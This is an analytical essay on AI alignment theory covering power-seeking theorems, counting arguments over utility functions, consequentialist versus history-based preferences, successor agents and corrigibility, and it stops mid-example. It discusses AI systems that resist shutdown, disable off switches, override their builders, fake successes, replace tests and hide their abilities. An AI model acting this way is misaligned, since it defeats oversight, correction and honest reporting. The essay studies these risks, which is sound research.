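With ten steps after the first instead of three, the fraction for histories rises to 1,024/1,025, while the other two stay the same. The fraction depends on how many separate numbers the utility function can assign on each side of the choice, so caring about what happens along the way isn't enough to raise it. If the agent draws one reward for each of the three states and adds up the rewards over the original three steps, it cares about the whole history, but On is still best only 2/3 of the time. Off earns three times the reward for off, while On can earn three times the reward for x or y, whichever is higher.

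The count of action sequences also assumes that the agent keeps running after it loses its influence. If the machine were really switched off, it would press no buttons, so there would be one sequence after Off and eight after On, and the fraction would go back to 8/9.

### Why Off can't win the count

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind for preferences over states. Their argument pairs up reward functions instead of drawing them at random. Suppose the reward is 3 for off, 2 for x and 1 for y, so that Off is best. If we swap the rewards of off and x, On becomes best. Every reward function that favours Off has a partner like this that favours On, and no two share a partner, so the reward functions that favour Off can never be a majority.

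Swapping off with y works as well, so the assignments that favour On outnumber those that favour Off by two to one. Of the six ways to assign 3, 2 and 1 to the three states, two favour Off and four favour On, and the same is true of any other three different numbers. For histories there are eight possible swaps, so the ratio is eight to one. For action sequences, we can swap each sequence that starts with Off for one that starts with On, and the two counts are always equal.

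A reward function's orbit is the set of all its rearrangements. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second.

Their agent moves among a finite number of states, can see which state it is in, and follows a policy that is optimal for its rewards. Later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. They define the power of a state s as

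Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over possible reward functions, V(s) is the most the agent can earn from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent has already received. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can either stay or move to one other state, and remain there, has a power of 2/3. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and it needn't involve control over anyone else.

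The first of their main results holds for any discount rate γ. For each of two actions, they list how often the agent would visit each state under every policy it could follow afterwards. Most reward functions favour the first action if swapping some pairs of states turns every entry on the second action's list into an entry on the first's, and if no third action leads to the same states.

That condition is hard to meet, so they proved another result for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. Suppose there are at least three states in which such an agent could stay for ever. For any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is usually one of these states, and the agent can't leave it, so under most reward functions the agent has to avoid entering it.

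The four-step model fits this result if we let it run for ever, with a free choice between x and y at each step. The three states the agent can stay in are then off, x and y. Alternating between x and y is never strictly better than staying in the better of the two. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

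The theorems don't show that gaining power is always the best route to a goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the most powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. A critic also pointed out that the results about actions don't apply where the agent can undo an action. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

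### From states to histories

Turner later compared different domains. In his example, an agent sees a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the start, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it starts with the second pixel, it can still produce (100 × 100)⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ different sequences of images. So for any utility function over those sequences, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 rearrangements make starting with the second pixel at least as good as starting with the first.

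With an image of 2 × 2 pixels, survival allows 4⁴⁹ sequences, or about 3 × 10²⁹. But the agent can reach only 2⁴ = 16 final images alive, plus one if it dies. If it has a reward for each state and maximises its average reward, only 16/17 of the possible reward functions favour survival.

Finally, Turner let the utility function depend on the agent's actions as well as the images. Each first action then leads to the same number of histories, and the tendency to seek power disappears. He described the optimal behaviour for such functions as random twitching. Shah's construction, which rewards an agent for whatever it does, needs a function of this kind.

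The reader's claim is therefore correct if a history is a sequence of states or observations, as in the reader's formal definition, but false if a history also includes actions that make no difference to the world. Utilities over the model's 256 policies would give the same answer as utilities over action sequences, since half of the policies start with Off.

The result also depends on what the final state records. If it records the earlier states, there are nine final states, and the fraction for On rises from 2/3 to 8/9. If it records every button the agent pressed, there are 16, and the fraction falls to 1/2. Turner noted that reversible physics has the second effect for an agent that sees the complete state, because each sequence of actions then leaves the world in a different state. Rewriting a preference in terms of such records doesn't change the agent's choices, but changes which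 other preferences we count alongside it.

In one chess experiment, a program assigned each position a random utility, and versions that looked further ahead reliably beat versions that looked less far. The deeper search favoured moves that left its pieces more mobile. If one move leads to 30 later positions and another leads to ten, the highest random value follows the first move three times out of four, ignoring the opponent's replies. Having more available moves also helps in ordinary chess, and even in a variant where each player tries to be checkmated, because forcing an opponent to do anything takes a strong position.

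### Which preferences would an agent really have?

The experimenters gave the chess program its random values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the objection that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If someone values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two values gives us a robber, but that doesn't mean the first person nearly became one. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements would favour some crime, but the person would hardly be more likely to commit one.

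This seems right about the theorems, which don't describe how an agent comes to have its values. The comparison is less reassuring about AI. We can be confident about the person because we know that most people grow up caring about others to some extent. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent, even one trained on imperfect data, to learn enough about morality to prefer being shut down to disempowering humanity. That is a further claim about training, which neither the theorems nor the objection to them supports.

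In a note added in 2023, Turner took a harsher view of his comparison of domains, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Besides the counting, his reasons were that real agents don't follow optimal policies, and that a reward function is a tool for adjusting a network during training, which the trained network needn't have as its goal. His follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimal policies, and he thought it treated reward more realistically.

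In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner calls the counting arguments in two of his own papers irrelevant. He mainly criticizes the argument that training will probably produce AIs that deceive their trainers, because more possible goals would lead an AI to deceive than to be honest. To show what is wrong with counting arguments, he borrows other critics' example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers.

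A network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers to add also gets new sums right. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gives wrong answers nearly everywhere else, so counting functions would lead us to expect a network that had memorised its examples and couldn't add. That prediction fails because training doesn't pick a function at random from those that fit.

A reader of the essay replied that the people usually associated with counting arguments don't endorse counting functions. One alternative is to count a network's parameter settings, since far more settings may produce some functions than others. Turner agreed this would be better, but said nobody understands networks well enough to do it.

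Another alternative is to give more weight to simple utility functions. Someone asked Turner whether his results would still hold, and his co-author Shah first thought they mostly would. Shah reasoned that if a simple function favours Off, its rearrangements should be only slightly more complicated, and more of them favour On than Off.

But each rearrangement takes some bits to specify. Suppose each extra bit halves a function's probability. If we start from a function over histories that favours Off, we need 3 bits to say which of the eight swaps to make. Each swapped function is then 1/8 as likely as the original, so all eight together are only as likely as the original. A program that works out the swaps also has to describe the environment, which another commenter thought would take well over 100 bits even in a very simple case. That would make the swapped functions less likely by a further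 factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰.

Shah withdrew the argument. It doesn't follow that simple functions tend to favour Off, because some of the swapped functions may have much shorter descriptions of their own. Turner thought simplicity would make little difference for utility functions that include actions, since a reward for one action is about as easy to describe as a reward for another.

### Dreamland

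Thorstad has another argument that doesn't depend on how training works. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

In the endless version of the model, we could replace off with four such states. The agent could then stay in any of six states, but only x and y require On, so On is best 1/3 of the time instead of 2/3. Yet the agent has no more influence over the rest of the world than before.

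Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to avoid. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would regard counting one sheep as much like counting another, and would value all of Dreamland about as much as shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second reply, but notes that defenders who give it must abandon the counting of states that made shutdown look unlikely.

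The second reply seems better. Dreier's problem about how finely to distinguish outcomes arises here too, because counting an agent's options requires deciding which differences the agent might care about. The 2/3, 8/9 and 1/2 in the four-step model come from three such decisions about the same world.

An agent that finds power useful may still not seek much of it. Thorstad, who had already questioned what such results show about AI risk in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would be willing to do so. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that agents may favour keeping their options open, but that disempowering people could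 reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the original claim. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the idea may not help much in predicting what agents will do, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. A fortune and a seat in parliament, for example, each allow things that the other doesn't.

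### Random preferences and chosen ones

Byrnes is discussing particular preferences over histories that someone might try to give an AI, and he doesn't claim that a random one would make an agent seek less power. For example, an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might lock that person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to keep their power the whole time has a reason not to do this.

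In a version of the four-step model, a preference for keeping a promise makes power less attractive without making it worthless. Suppose ending in x is worth v, which is between 0 and 1, and ending in y or off is worth 0. An agent that cares only about the final state picks On whenever v is above 0. Now suppose the agent has promised to pick Off, and keeping the promise is worth 0.3 to it. It then picks On only if v is more than 0.3. If v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it picks On 70 per cent of the time instead of always.

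Random preferences over histories can have the opposite effect. An agent that values the final state off at 1 and the other final states at 0 picks Off. If a random amount between 0 and 2 is added to the value of each of the nine histories, the agent picks On about 39 per cent of the time. This is because eight of the nine histories follow from On, so at least one of them is likely to receive a large amount.

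So the reader was right about most of the functions in the larger domain, but Byrnes can still be right about the ones he would choose. Turner's results give Byrnes some support, because Turner concluded that power-seeking comes from valuing observations or states of the world and may not arise in an AI that values its actions directly. Byrnes's category of "other kinds of preferences" includes preferences about both actions and histories, and Turner's count gives different results for the two.

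Byrnes claims only that an AI that wants the world to keep some property continuously need not show instrumental convergence, or at least not all of it in full force. The weaker version is easier to defend. An AI that wants a lake to be clean in 2100 might pollute it for decades to pay for a better clean-up, while one that wants the lake to be clean at every moment would reject that plan. But the second AI would still have a use for money, guards and influence over the factories upstream, and would need them sooner.

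## Whether training and self-modification favour preferences about outcomes

An AI that wants a lake to be clean at every moment matters in practice only if somebody can train one and it still wants this once it is powerful. Rivals with simpler aims might displace the AI, the AI might drop the preference after thinking about it, or training might never produce the preference. *Foom & Doom 2* presents these possibilities as three arguments for expecting pure consequentialists, and Byrnes replies to each.

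### Competition between AIs

The first argument is that AIs that care only about future states will outcompete AIs that also care about other things. Byrnes doesn't find this strong, because he expects a single superintelligent AI to become powerful enough to stop anyone from building a rival. An AI can be consequentialist enough to reach that position without being a pure consequentialist. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't one, and Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of von Neumann could prevent any other AI from being created.

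This reply depends on his forecast. Suppose instead that two AIs start with equal resources and coexist for a long time. One increases its resources by 10 per cent a year, and the other, which has scruples, by 9 per cent. The second AI will hold about 29 per cent of the combined total after 100 years and about 1 per cent after 500.

If one AI wins outright early on, a handicap of this size hardly matters. An AI whose scruples make a two-year project take 1 per cent longer finishes about a week late, and loses only if a rival is less than a week behind. Scruples may also help an AI, since builders would rather deal with one that asks for their agreement, although a pure consequentialist would also ask while it still needed them.

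### Competition within one AI

The second argument is that when an impure consequentialist reflects on its own preferences, the ones about outcomes will override the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated, but he is a bit uncertain and mainly says that he has seen no compelling version of the argument.

Byrnes criticises two arguments that preferences about outcomes will override an AI's other preferences. In the first, people talk about "optimization pressure" as if it came from outside the AI. Byrnes replies that the AI itself does the optimising, and will apply its intelligence to the things it wants, by methods it is willing to use. In the second, people imagine the other preferences as rules that the AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Byrnes points out that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may put all their creativity into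 it.

Jeremy Gillen thought the second reply missed the point, because an agent with a constraint and other goals will look for ways to satisfy all of them, however enthusiastic it is about the constraint. The agent would see what an onlooker calls a loophole as a clever solution. His example is a person who is disgusted by picking up insects. They may not want to lose the disgust, but they would be happy to find someone, or build something, to pick the insects up for them. If the disgust got in the way of enough other goals, they might agree to lose it.

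Wanting to be a good friend covers nearly everything one does to the friend, so it leaves few loopholes. Disgust at insects covers much less, only touching them with one's own fingers. How widely Gillen's argument applies therefore depends on which preferences an AI has.

### An objector builds a successor

Gillen also gave a sharper version of the second argument. He argued that an AI that doesn't want to commit murder won't necessarily build a successor that shares this preference, while an AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants this too. He concluded that an agent needs extra machinery to pass on non-consequentialist preferences, and he considered self-modification similar to building a successor.

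Consider three agents that each value a certain project at 5. The first assigns −10 to any killing that it carries out itself. The second assigns −10 to any killing by itself, by anything it builds, or by anything those things build. The third assigns −10 to every death, whatever the cause. Each faces two choices:

- It can build a machine that will finish the project but kill one person on the way.
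- Two people will die unless it kills a third person itself.

| What the agent objects to | Builds the machine? | Kills one to save two? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing by itself | yes (5 against 0) | no (−10 against 0) |
| Killing by itself or its creations | no (−5 against 0) | no (−10 against 0) |
| Deaths from any cause | no (−5 against 0) | yes (−10 against −20) |

The first agent behaves as Gillen predicts. Its preference is indexical, meaning that it refers to the agent itself, and the machine is a different agent.

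An agent's preference that it not kill anyone itself doesn't pass to its successor by default. If the agent builds a successor that cares about exactly the same things, the successor will want *the first agent* not to kill, but will have no objection to killing people itself. To make the successor object to that too, the first agent would have to copy the words "I do not kill" and let "I" refer to the successor, but the first agent's preferences give it no reason to do so.

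Gillen's argument counts against indexical preferences, but it doesn't favour final states over histories. An agent that wants to be rich in 2100 has a preference purely about a future state, yet it will want a successor that makes the original agent rich, not one that wants riches for itself. An agent that wants the lake to be clean at every moment cares about the whole history, and it will want a successor with exactly the same preference.

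The second agent in the table has the extra machinery. Byrnes suggested that people have something similar, an intuitive notion of responsibility that extends to what they build. Under this notion, someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend, even though they didn't pull the trigger themselves. He wasn't sure whether the notion would hold up under careful philosophical thought, or whether he was just turning "I want to be a good friend" into "I want you to continuously thrive", which isn't indexical. Gillen thought that a sense of responsibility could give an agent a lot of stability, but that the versions with the fewest loopholes looked more like goals about consequences than rules about particular acts.

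The table suggests that responsibility is more than a disguised goal about consequences. The second and third agents both refuse to build the machine, but only the second also refuses to kill one person to save two.

### Whether integrity would last

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher in the same discussion, thought disgust was a poor model of the values people would want an AI to have. He imagined an AI that values honesty, integrity and loyalty for their own sake. Its employers ask it to build a successor with the same values, to extend those values wherever they might break down, and to tell them if it would not really try. Greenblatt thought such an AI would try to pass its values on, or would at least warn its employers that it couldn't be relied on.

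Gillen agreed that this machinery would be enough, but objected that nobody knows how to build it so that it keeps working as the AI becomes more intelligent, corrects its own biases and finds new options.

Greenblatt expected training to have one of three results: the AI acquires integrity in a stable form, acquires a distorted version, or doesn't acquire it at all, perhaps because it is pretending for the sake of longer-term aims. If the AI isn't pretending, he thought behavioural tests could show fairly well whether the training had worked. He still considered the chance of a catastrophe substantial.

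He also found it bizarre that someone could endorse a norm on reflection and not pass it on, and asked, "what is your future self if not a successor?" This is a good question about self-modification. If the first agent in the table counts its modified self as "I", then deleting its objection would lead to killings that it now values at −10, so it will keep the objection. Byrnes had given much the same answer in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. He accepted that preferences over future states have the advantage of being stable under reflection, but thought an agent could get this stability in other ways.

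The answer is less secure for a program than for a person. A program may run as many copies at once, and its developers may edit one copy and keep the rest. The word "I" doesn't settle whether it includes an edited copy, and an AI could count the copy as itself for one purpose and not for another.

Gillen asked how people manage to have integrity. He said his own was largely a matter of considering consequences, including whether the other person will end up better off by their own standards and whether they understand what he is doing. He also follows some soft rules, such as not learning things the person would prefer to keep private, mainly to stop himself from rationalising something hurtful. Greenblatt, as Gillen understood him, thought of integrity as a matter of principle. Either kind of person would keep most promises, so we could not easily tell from their behaviour which account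 is right.

### How much of the disagreement is verbal

Byrnes answered the successor argument by pointing to preferences of the form "I want the world to continuously retain a certain property". The lake preference is one of these. Successors can inherit it because it isn't indexical, and it isn't only about the distant future.

Gillen accepted that such goals work well with successors and self-modification, and said he would be surprised if Yudkowsky disagreed. But he would still call them consequentialist, because what the agent does depends mainly on consequences. He also thought they were roughly long-term, since most of the agent's effort would probably go towards the long-term future.

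In an earlier discussion, in the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes had treated the two distinctions as independent and thought all four combinations possible:

| | Only the state afterwards | Also what happens along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the agent | "I am rich in 2100" | "I never tell a lie" |
| Doesn't refer to the agent | "The lake is clean in 2100" | "The lake is clean at every moment" |

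Byrnes thinks that instrumental convergence depends on the column, not the row. The successor argument depends on the row. Byrnes and Gillen agree about how stable all the preferences in the bottom row are, but disagree about whether to call the one on the right "consequentialist". Both also expect advanced AIs to be impure consequentialists in Byrnes's sense, so this part of their disagreement is almost entirely about wording.

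The choice of term affects how easily readers can follow the argument. Someone who hears that a powerful AI will be "consequentialist", in Gillen's sense, may conclude that it would pollute the lake for decades to pay for a better clean-up, but that follows only if the word is used in Byrnes's sense.

Gillen and Greenblatt can describe the same AI in the same words and still make different predictions about whether its honesty will last, so their disagreement is substantive. Whether anyone can give an AI a preference from the right-hand column in the first place is also a substantive question.

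### The demand to write it down

The commenter who asked Byrnes to write down his utility function was apparently Simon Skade, who writes about AI alignment. Skade expected the function to be complex, and worried that an author who doesn't write it down can imagine a different trade-off in each case and come to believe that the proposal always works.

In the earlier discussion, Skade tried a candidate function that multiplied a score for the AI's task by a score for whether its operators remained in control, and expected it to reach its maximum somewhere undesirable. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of bridges it finishes, multiplied by the share of its changes to the plans that the builders agree to. It can finish five bridges with full agreement, for a utility of 5 × 1 = 5, or ten bridges with 60 per cent agreement, for 10 × 0.6 = 6. It will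 choose to finish ten and override the builders on two changes in every five. This problem could be missed if the AI were described only as caring about both bridges and agreement.

Skade also warned about an AI that uses one utility function in some cases and a second in others. While it is using the first, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it always uses the first. For example, an AI that follows u₁ on weekdays and u₂ at weekends has a reason on Friday to replace u₂ with u₁ before the weekend starts.

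Byrnes replied that one can always put everything into a single function. This does remove the problem if the function covers histories:

U(h) = Σ u₁(sₜ) over weekdays + Σ u₂(sₜ) over weekends,

where sₜ is the state on day t. An AI that always maximises U has no reason on Friday to change what it will do on Saturday, because it already gives Saturday's u₂ its full weight.

Byrnes knew of no mathematical theory that could accommodate even the concept of going to a football game, and he wouldn't publish one if he had it, because he thought it could be dangerous. But human brains evidently handle such concepts, and he expected future AIs to do so too. Skade answered that good abstract concepts, such as probability, force and fairness, usually have simple mathematical cores, and that people discover that two desires conflict by trying to find those cores.

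There are two worries here: the function might be too complex for training to produce, and nobody knows which trade-offs it would contain.

The first worry seems weaker for language models than for a system that learned everything from scratch. Joe Carlsmith, writing about whether AIs with strange motives can be safe, notes that these models first train on a vast amount of human text, so they understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. He contrasts this with natural selection, which couldn't have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of a gene. A full definition of honesty might be extremely long, but a system that already has the concept needs only a short addition that points to it. Carlsmith accepts that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it.

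The second worry remains. Training can give an AI a concept of agreement that no one can write down, but the AI may still prefer ten bridges with 60 per cent agreement to five bridges with full agreement.

### Selection by training

According to the last of Byrnes's three arguments, training keeps whatever gets the highest reward, and in the limit that means AIs that explicitly pursue high reward and nothing else. The argument also predicts that real AIs will come closer to that limit as training methods improve.

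Byrnes takes this argument more seriously than the other two. He thinks it points to "something real and scary" for the kind of AI he expects, which would learn mainly by reinforcement learning, as he believes brains do. But he traces the danger to what he calls behaviorist reward functions, which score what the AI visibly does and so can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things".

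Suppose an AI tries 100 tasks and has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding honestly at each. In ten of them, it could fake a success that the grader would never detect. An AI that never fakes a success scores 60 on average. One that fakes those ten and does the rest honestly scores an average of 90 × 0.6 + 10 = 64. Training that rewards only the score will favour the second AI, even if the grader punishes every fake it finds.

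But the second AI might also like to explain each step to its users, which wouldn't lower its reward. Selection for reward removes only preferences that lower reward, so it need not produce a pure consequentialist, which would care only about outcomes.

Human beings are some evidence that a process can select for outcomes without producing pure consequentialists. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people care about football games and about what sort of friend they are. Byrnes thinks evolution produced innate drives, such as hunger, which then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. He expects AI programmers to design the drives themselves, which he thinks is probably safer, though he believes no one yet knows which drives to choose. He thinks the human brain produces compassion through reward functions that aren't behaviorist, and he is trying to work out how.

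A capable agent can also influence its own training. In the systems Byrnes has in mind, the AI judges a plan by a learned estimate of how rewarding it will be, and the actual reward corrects that estimate after the AI acts. If the agent avoids an experience, it never gets this correction, as when someone refuses an addictive drug because they don't want to become a person who craves it. The correction also comes too late for some acts the agent can't undo, such as editing its own reward function. An AI could in this way protect a preference from training that would have removed it, whether or not its developers wanted it to have that preference.

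### What reinforcement learning does to language models

Developers now train language models in several stages, so it is possible to ask what each one contributes. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback follows, and gives the model more reward for answers that raters like. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

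Byrnes argued in June 2025 that almost all of a model's competence came from pretraining. He offered a "somewhat-made-up" example of a model trying to produce a difficult proof:

| After which stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None (random starting values) | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Pretraining | 0.1 per cent |
| Feedback from people or AIs | 1 per cent |
| Checkable results | 30 per cent |

One can measure each stage by how many times it doubles the chance of success. Pretraining doubles it about 156 times, feedback 3.3 times and checkable results 4.9 times. On these numbers, pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the doublings, a little below the 99 per cent that Byrnes mentions. He meant the numbers as guesses and expected the pattern to change if developers greatly expanded the last stage.

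Even if the guesses are right, the later stages could still matter a lot to what a model pursues. Suppose a pretrained model is 30 times as likely to solve a coding task honestly as to cheat. Doubling the odds of cheating 4.9 times would make the two equally likely. Pretraining supplies the possible ways of behaving, and quite a small amount of reinforcement can decide between them.

Byrnes thinks the two later stages have different effects. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given a good opportunity, and everything else, including incoherent and grumpy answers. Suppose the shares are 60, 6 and 34 per cent. Raters can remove most of the last group but can't tell the first two apart, so the model ends up with about 91 per cent lasting niceness and 9 per cent treacherous niceness, still a ratio of ten to one. Training on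 checkable results then rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share.

The shares above are invented, and his own version is a schematic drawing without measurements. He based the last step partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that recent reasoning models lied and cheated more than the previous generation. These reports are weak evidence about the size of the effect, because users can report only the lies they catch and may give newer models harder tasks with more opportunities to cheat.

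The evidence that faulty tasks teach models to cheat is firmer. According to Byrnes, both Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted using training environments in which a model could succeed, and did, by lying and cheating. He expects developers to fix such faults, and describes the remaining problem as how much trustworthiness models lose as developers make them more competent. He doesn't know whether developers can reduce that loss to zero.

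It is hard to say what a model that cheats in this way prefers. A model that writes code might replace the tests with ones that always report success. Such a model clearly doesn't want a working program, since replacing the tests doesn't produce one. It may want the tests to report success, which is a preference about a record, like that of an AI that hacks its logbook. It may want its trainers' approval. Or it may have acquired a habit of editing tests, with no preference about anything that follows. The edited file is consistent with all three of these explanations.

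Researchers would have to vary the situation to tell the other explanations apart. They could tell the model that nobody will read the test report, or that a second program will check the code later. A model acting out of habit would edit the tests anyway, while one that wanted approval would stop if the second check was likely to expose it. But a model that recognised the experiment could adjust its behaviour to suit.

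### What current misbehaviour seems to be for

Carlsmith surveys cases in which models deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hid their abilities or resisted being turned off. He reads most of them as attempts to serve fairly familiar goals, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing the task in the prompt. In others, the model seems to have taken on a different character, or perhaps to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not seen a model go badly wrong in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, but said this could change fast. He was about to start work at Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself.

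He also complains that people who worry about AI count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that making AI safe is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This is a fair complaint about how people use incident reports. We can't use them to estimate how often models behave well, because nobody files a report when an agent finishes its work and stops.

Wanting to finish the task in the prompt is close to a preference about a final state, but the task usually ends within hours or days. Byrnes is concerned with preferences about the world long after the agent has acted. If a model breaks rules to finish today's task, that is evidence that the result can outweigh the rules, but it may not be evidence of any preference about next year.

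Good behaviour has its own ambiguity, which Carlsmith's framework helps to explain. He considers how satisfied an AI is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue, how averse it is to the steps that going rogue would require, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. Call these S, I, F and A, and let p be its chance of success. One simple way to combine them is to suppose that the AI goes rogue when

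pA − (1 − p)F − I > S.

Let A and F be 10 and S be 4. If p is 0.5, the first two terms cancel, and the AI behaves well whether I is 0 or 7. If p rises to 1, the AI goes rogue when I is 0, since 10 is more than 4, but not when I is 7, since 10 − 7 is only 3. The aversion I is a preference about the AI's own acts. As long as the AI has little chance of succeeding, we can't tell from its good behaviour whether it has that preference.

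Carlsmith wants AIs to be safe mainly because of I, meaning that they reject dangerous options as such, the way a virtuous person does. He would prefer them to have no long-term goals of their own beyond what following instructions safely requires. He thinks their motives needn't be very human, as long as they reject the dangerous options they actually meet. He acknowledges the familiar worry that an AI with some long-term goals may take the nearest route to which it has no objection, which is another form of Gillen's point about loopholes. In the example, an AI with I = 7 for one route and I = 1 for another would take the second once p reached 1, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 4.

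### Asking models what they prefer

Researchers can also ask a language model about its preferences directly, using the usual method for people. They describe two options, ask which is better, repeat this for many pairs, and find the utility function that best fits the answers. If the model's answers are consistent, a function fitted to some of the pairs will also predict its answers to the rest.

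But the experimenter chooses which options the model compares. If every option is a short description of how things end up, such as "ten people are cured" or "the lake is clean in 2100", the fitted function can only rank end states. A good fit would show that the model's answers are consistent, but not that the model ignores how those end states come about.

A study could test this with the edited theft, in which earning $100 and stealing it lead to the same final state. A model that reliably preferred earning the money would have preferences about more than the final state. The study would also need pairs in which the two kinds of preference conflict, such as $100 earned against $150 stolen, to measure how much weight the model gives to history.

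Such a result would need careful interpretation, because a model that had only learned to imitate people would give the same answer. Most people prefer the honest version and have written a great deal that implies it. Byrnes makes imitation central to his account of why language models seem nice. A person who sees someone queueing for ice cream joins the queue only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. A pretrained model that reads about people queueing becomes more likely to produce text in which someone queues, whether or not it wants anything. Its stated preferences may likewise come from its training text, and may or may not guide its actions when it has tools and a task to finish.

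### Rules about a model's own acts

AI developers also publish rules for their models, and some of these rules limit what a model may do but don't give it an outcome to promote. One example is a rule never to help anyone make a biological weapon. A model that follows this rule will refuse to help make one weapon even if its refusal leads someone else to make two. A model whose goal was to minimise the number of such weapons would help in that case, and might also try to sabotage laboratories.

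These rules show that some developers want their models to have preferences, or at least habits, that aren't about outcomes, but the rules are only indirect evidence of what the models prefer. Byrnes regards written principles, like most training after pretraining, as a way of favouring some of the patterns that pretraining produced over others. A model may refuse because it objects to the act, because it expects a low score for helping, or because refusals usually follow such requests in its training data.

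The rules are also indexical, so the successor argument applies to them. This matters less at present because developers can impose the same rules on each new model, whatever the previous model's preferences. But if models come to design their successors with little supervision, a model that objects only to making weapons itself would have no reason of its own to give its successor the same rule.

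Byrnes doubts that we can learn much from today's models about the AIs he fears most, which wouldn't learn by imitating text. If language models do become far more capable, he expects this to come from more selection for success and less influence from human writing, which would weaken the source of their good behaviour. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* accepted much of this but was more hopeful, arguing that if developers add the dangerous ingredients to language models one at a time, researchers will be able to study intermediate systems before the last ingredient goes in.

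## What the choice means for an agent that accepts shutdown

Studying an intermediate system is much safer if people can switch it off when something goes wrong. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes describes a corrigible AI as one that lets people switch it off and change its goals. It doesn't disable its off switch, and it repairs the switch if it breaks. It also doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. Byrnes takes this narrow sense of "corrigible" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He associates a stronger, vaguer sense with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. That sense is closer to "behaves as its programmers intended".

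### Why future-state preferences fit badly

Suppose an AI cares only about how many paperclips exist on Friday. There will be ten if it works all week, but only four if someone switches it off on Monday. Disabling the switch doesn't reduce the number of paperclips, so the AI disables it.

Its designers could add a bonus for being off on Friday. The AI then compares 10 with 4 plus the bonus. With a bonus of 5 it still disables the switch, and with a bonus of 7 it presses the switch itself. Only a bonus of exactly 6 leaves it with no reason to do either. If the AI then finds a better wire supplier and expects 12 paperclips, a bonus of 6 is too small and it disables the switch again.

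Interfering usually takes some effort, which slightly widens the range of bonuses that work. If disabling or pressing the switch means making one fewer paperclip, any bonus between 5 and 7 works in the original case, but that range is still narrow.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes two theorems, one from Nate Soares and colleagues' *Corrigibility* (2015) and one of Thornley's own. They show that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when people shut it down. An agent that wants to run longer may resist shutdown, and one that wants to stop sooner may seek it, which makes that agent useless.

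Byrnes also discusses an apparent solution: making the AI want whatever future its overseer would want. Yudkowsky had argued that this fails because such an AI might resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take her brain apart to find out exactly which future she preferred, and then build that future. The AI would treat her instruction to stop only as evidence about what she wants, and it may expect to learn more by examining her brain.

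### "End up" in control or "remain" in control

Byrnes was tempted to conclude that preferences purely about future states are incompatible with corrigibility. Being able to turn off an AI when we want to is not a fact about the state of the world after the AI has finished. So he sketched an AI that also has preferences about things other than future states.

The AI judges how well each possible plan matches the concepts "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two judgments, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

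The word "remain" is important. Suppose the AI scores each plan as

score = paperclips + 5 × control,

where control is 1 if the plan matches the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Plan A takes control away from people and gives it back later, and makes 10 paperclips. Plan B never takes control and makes 6.

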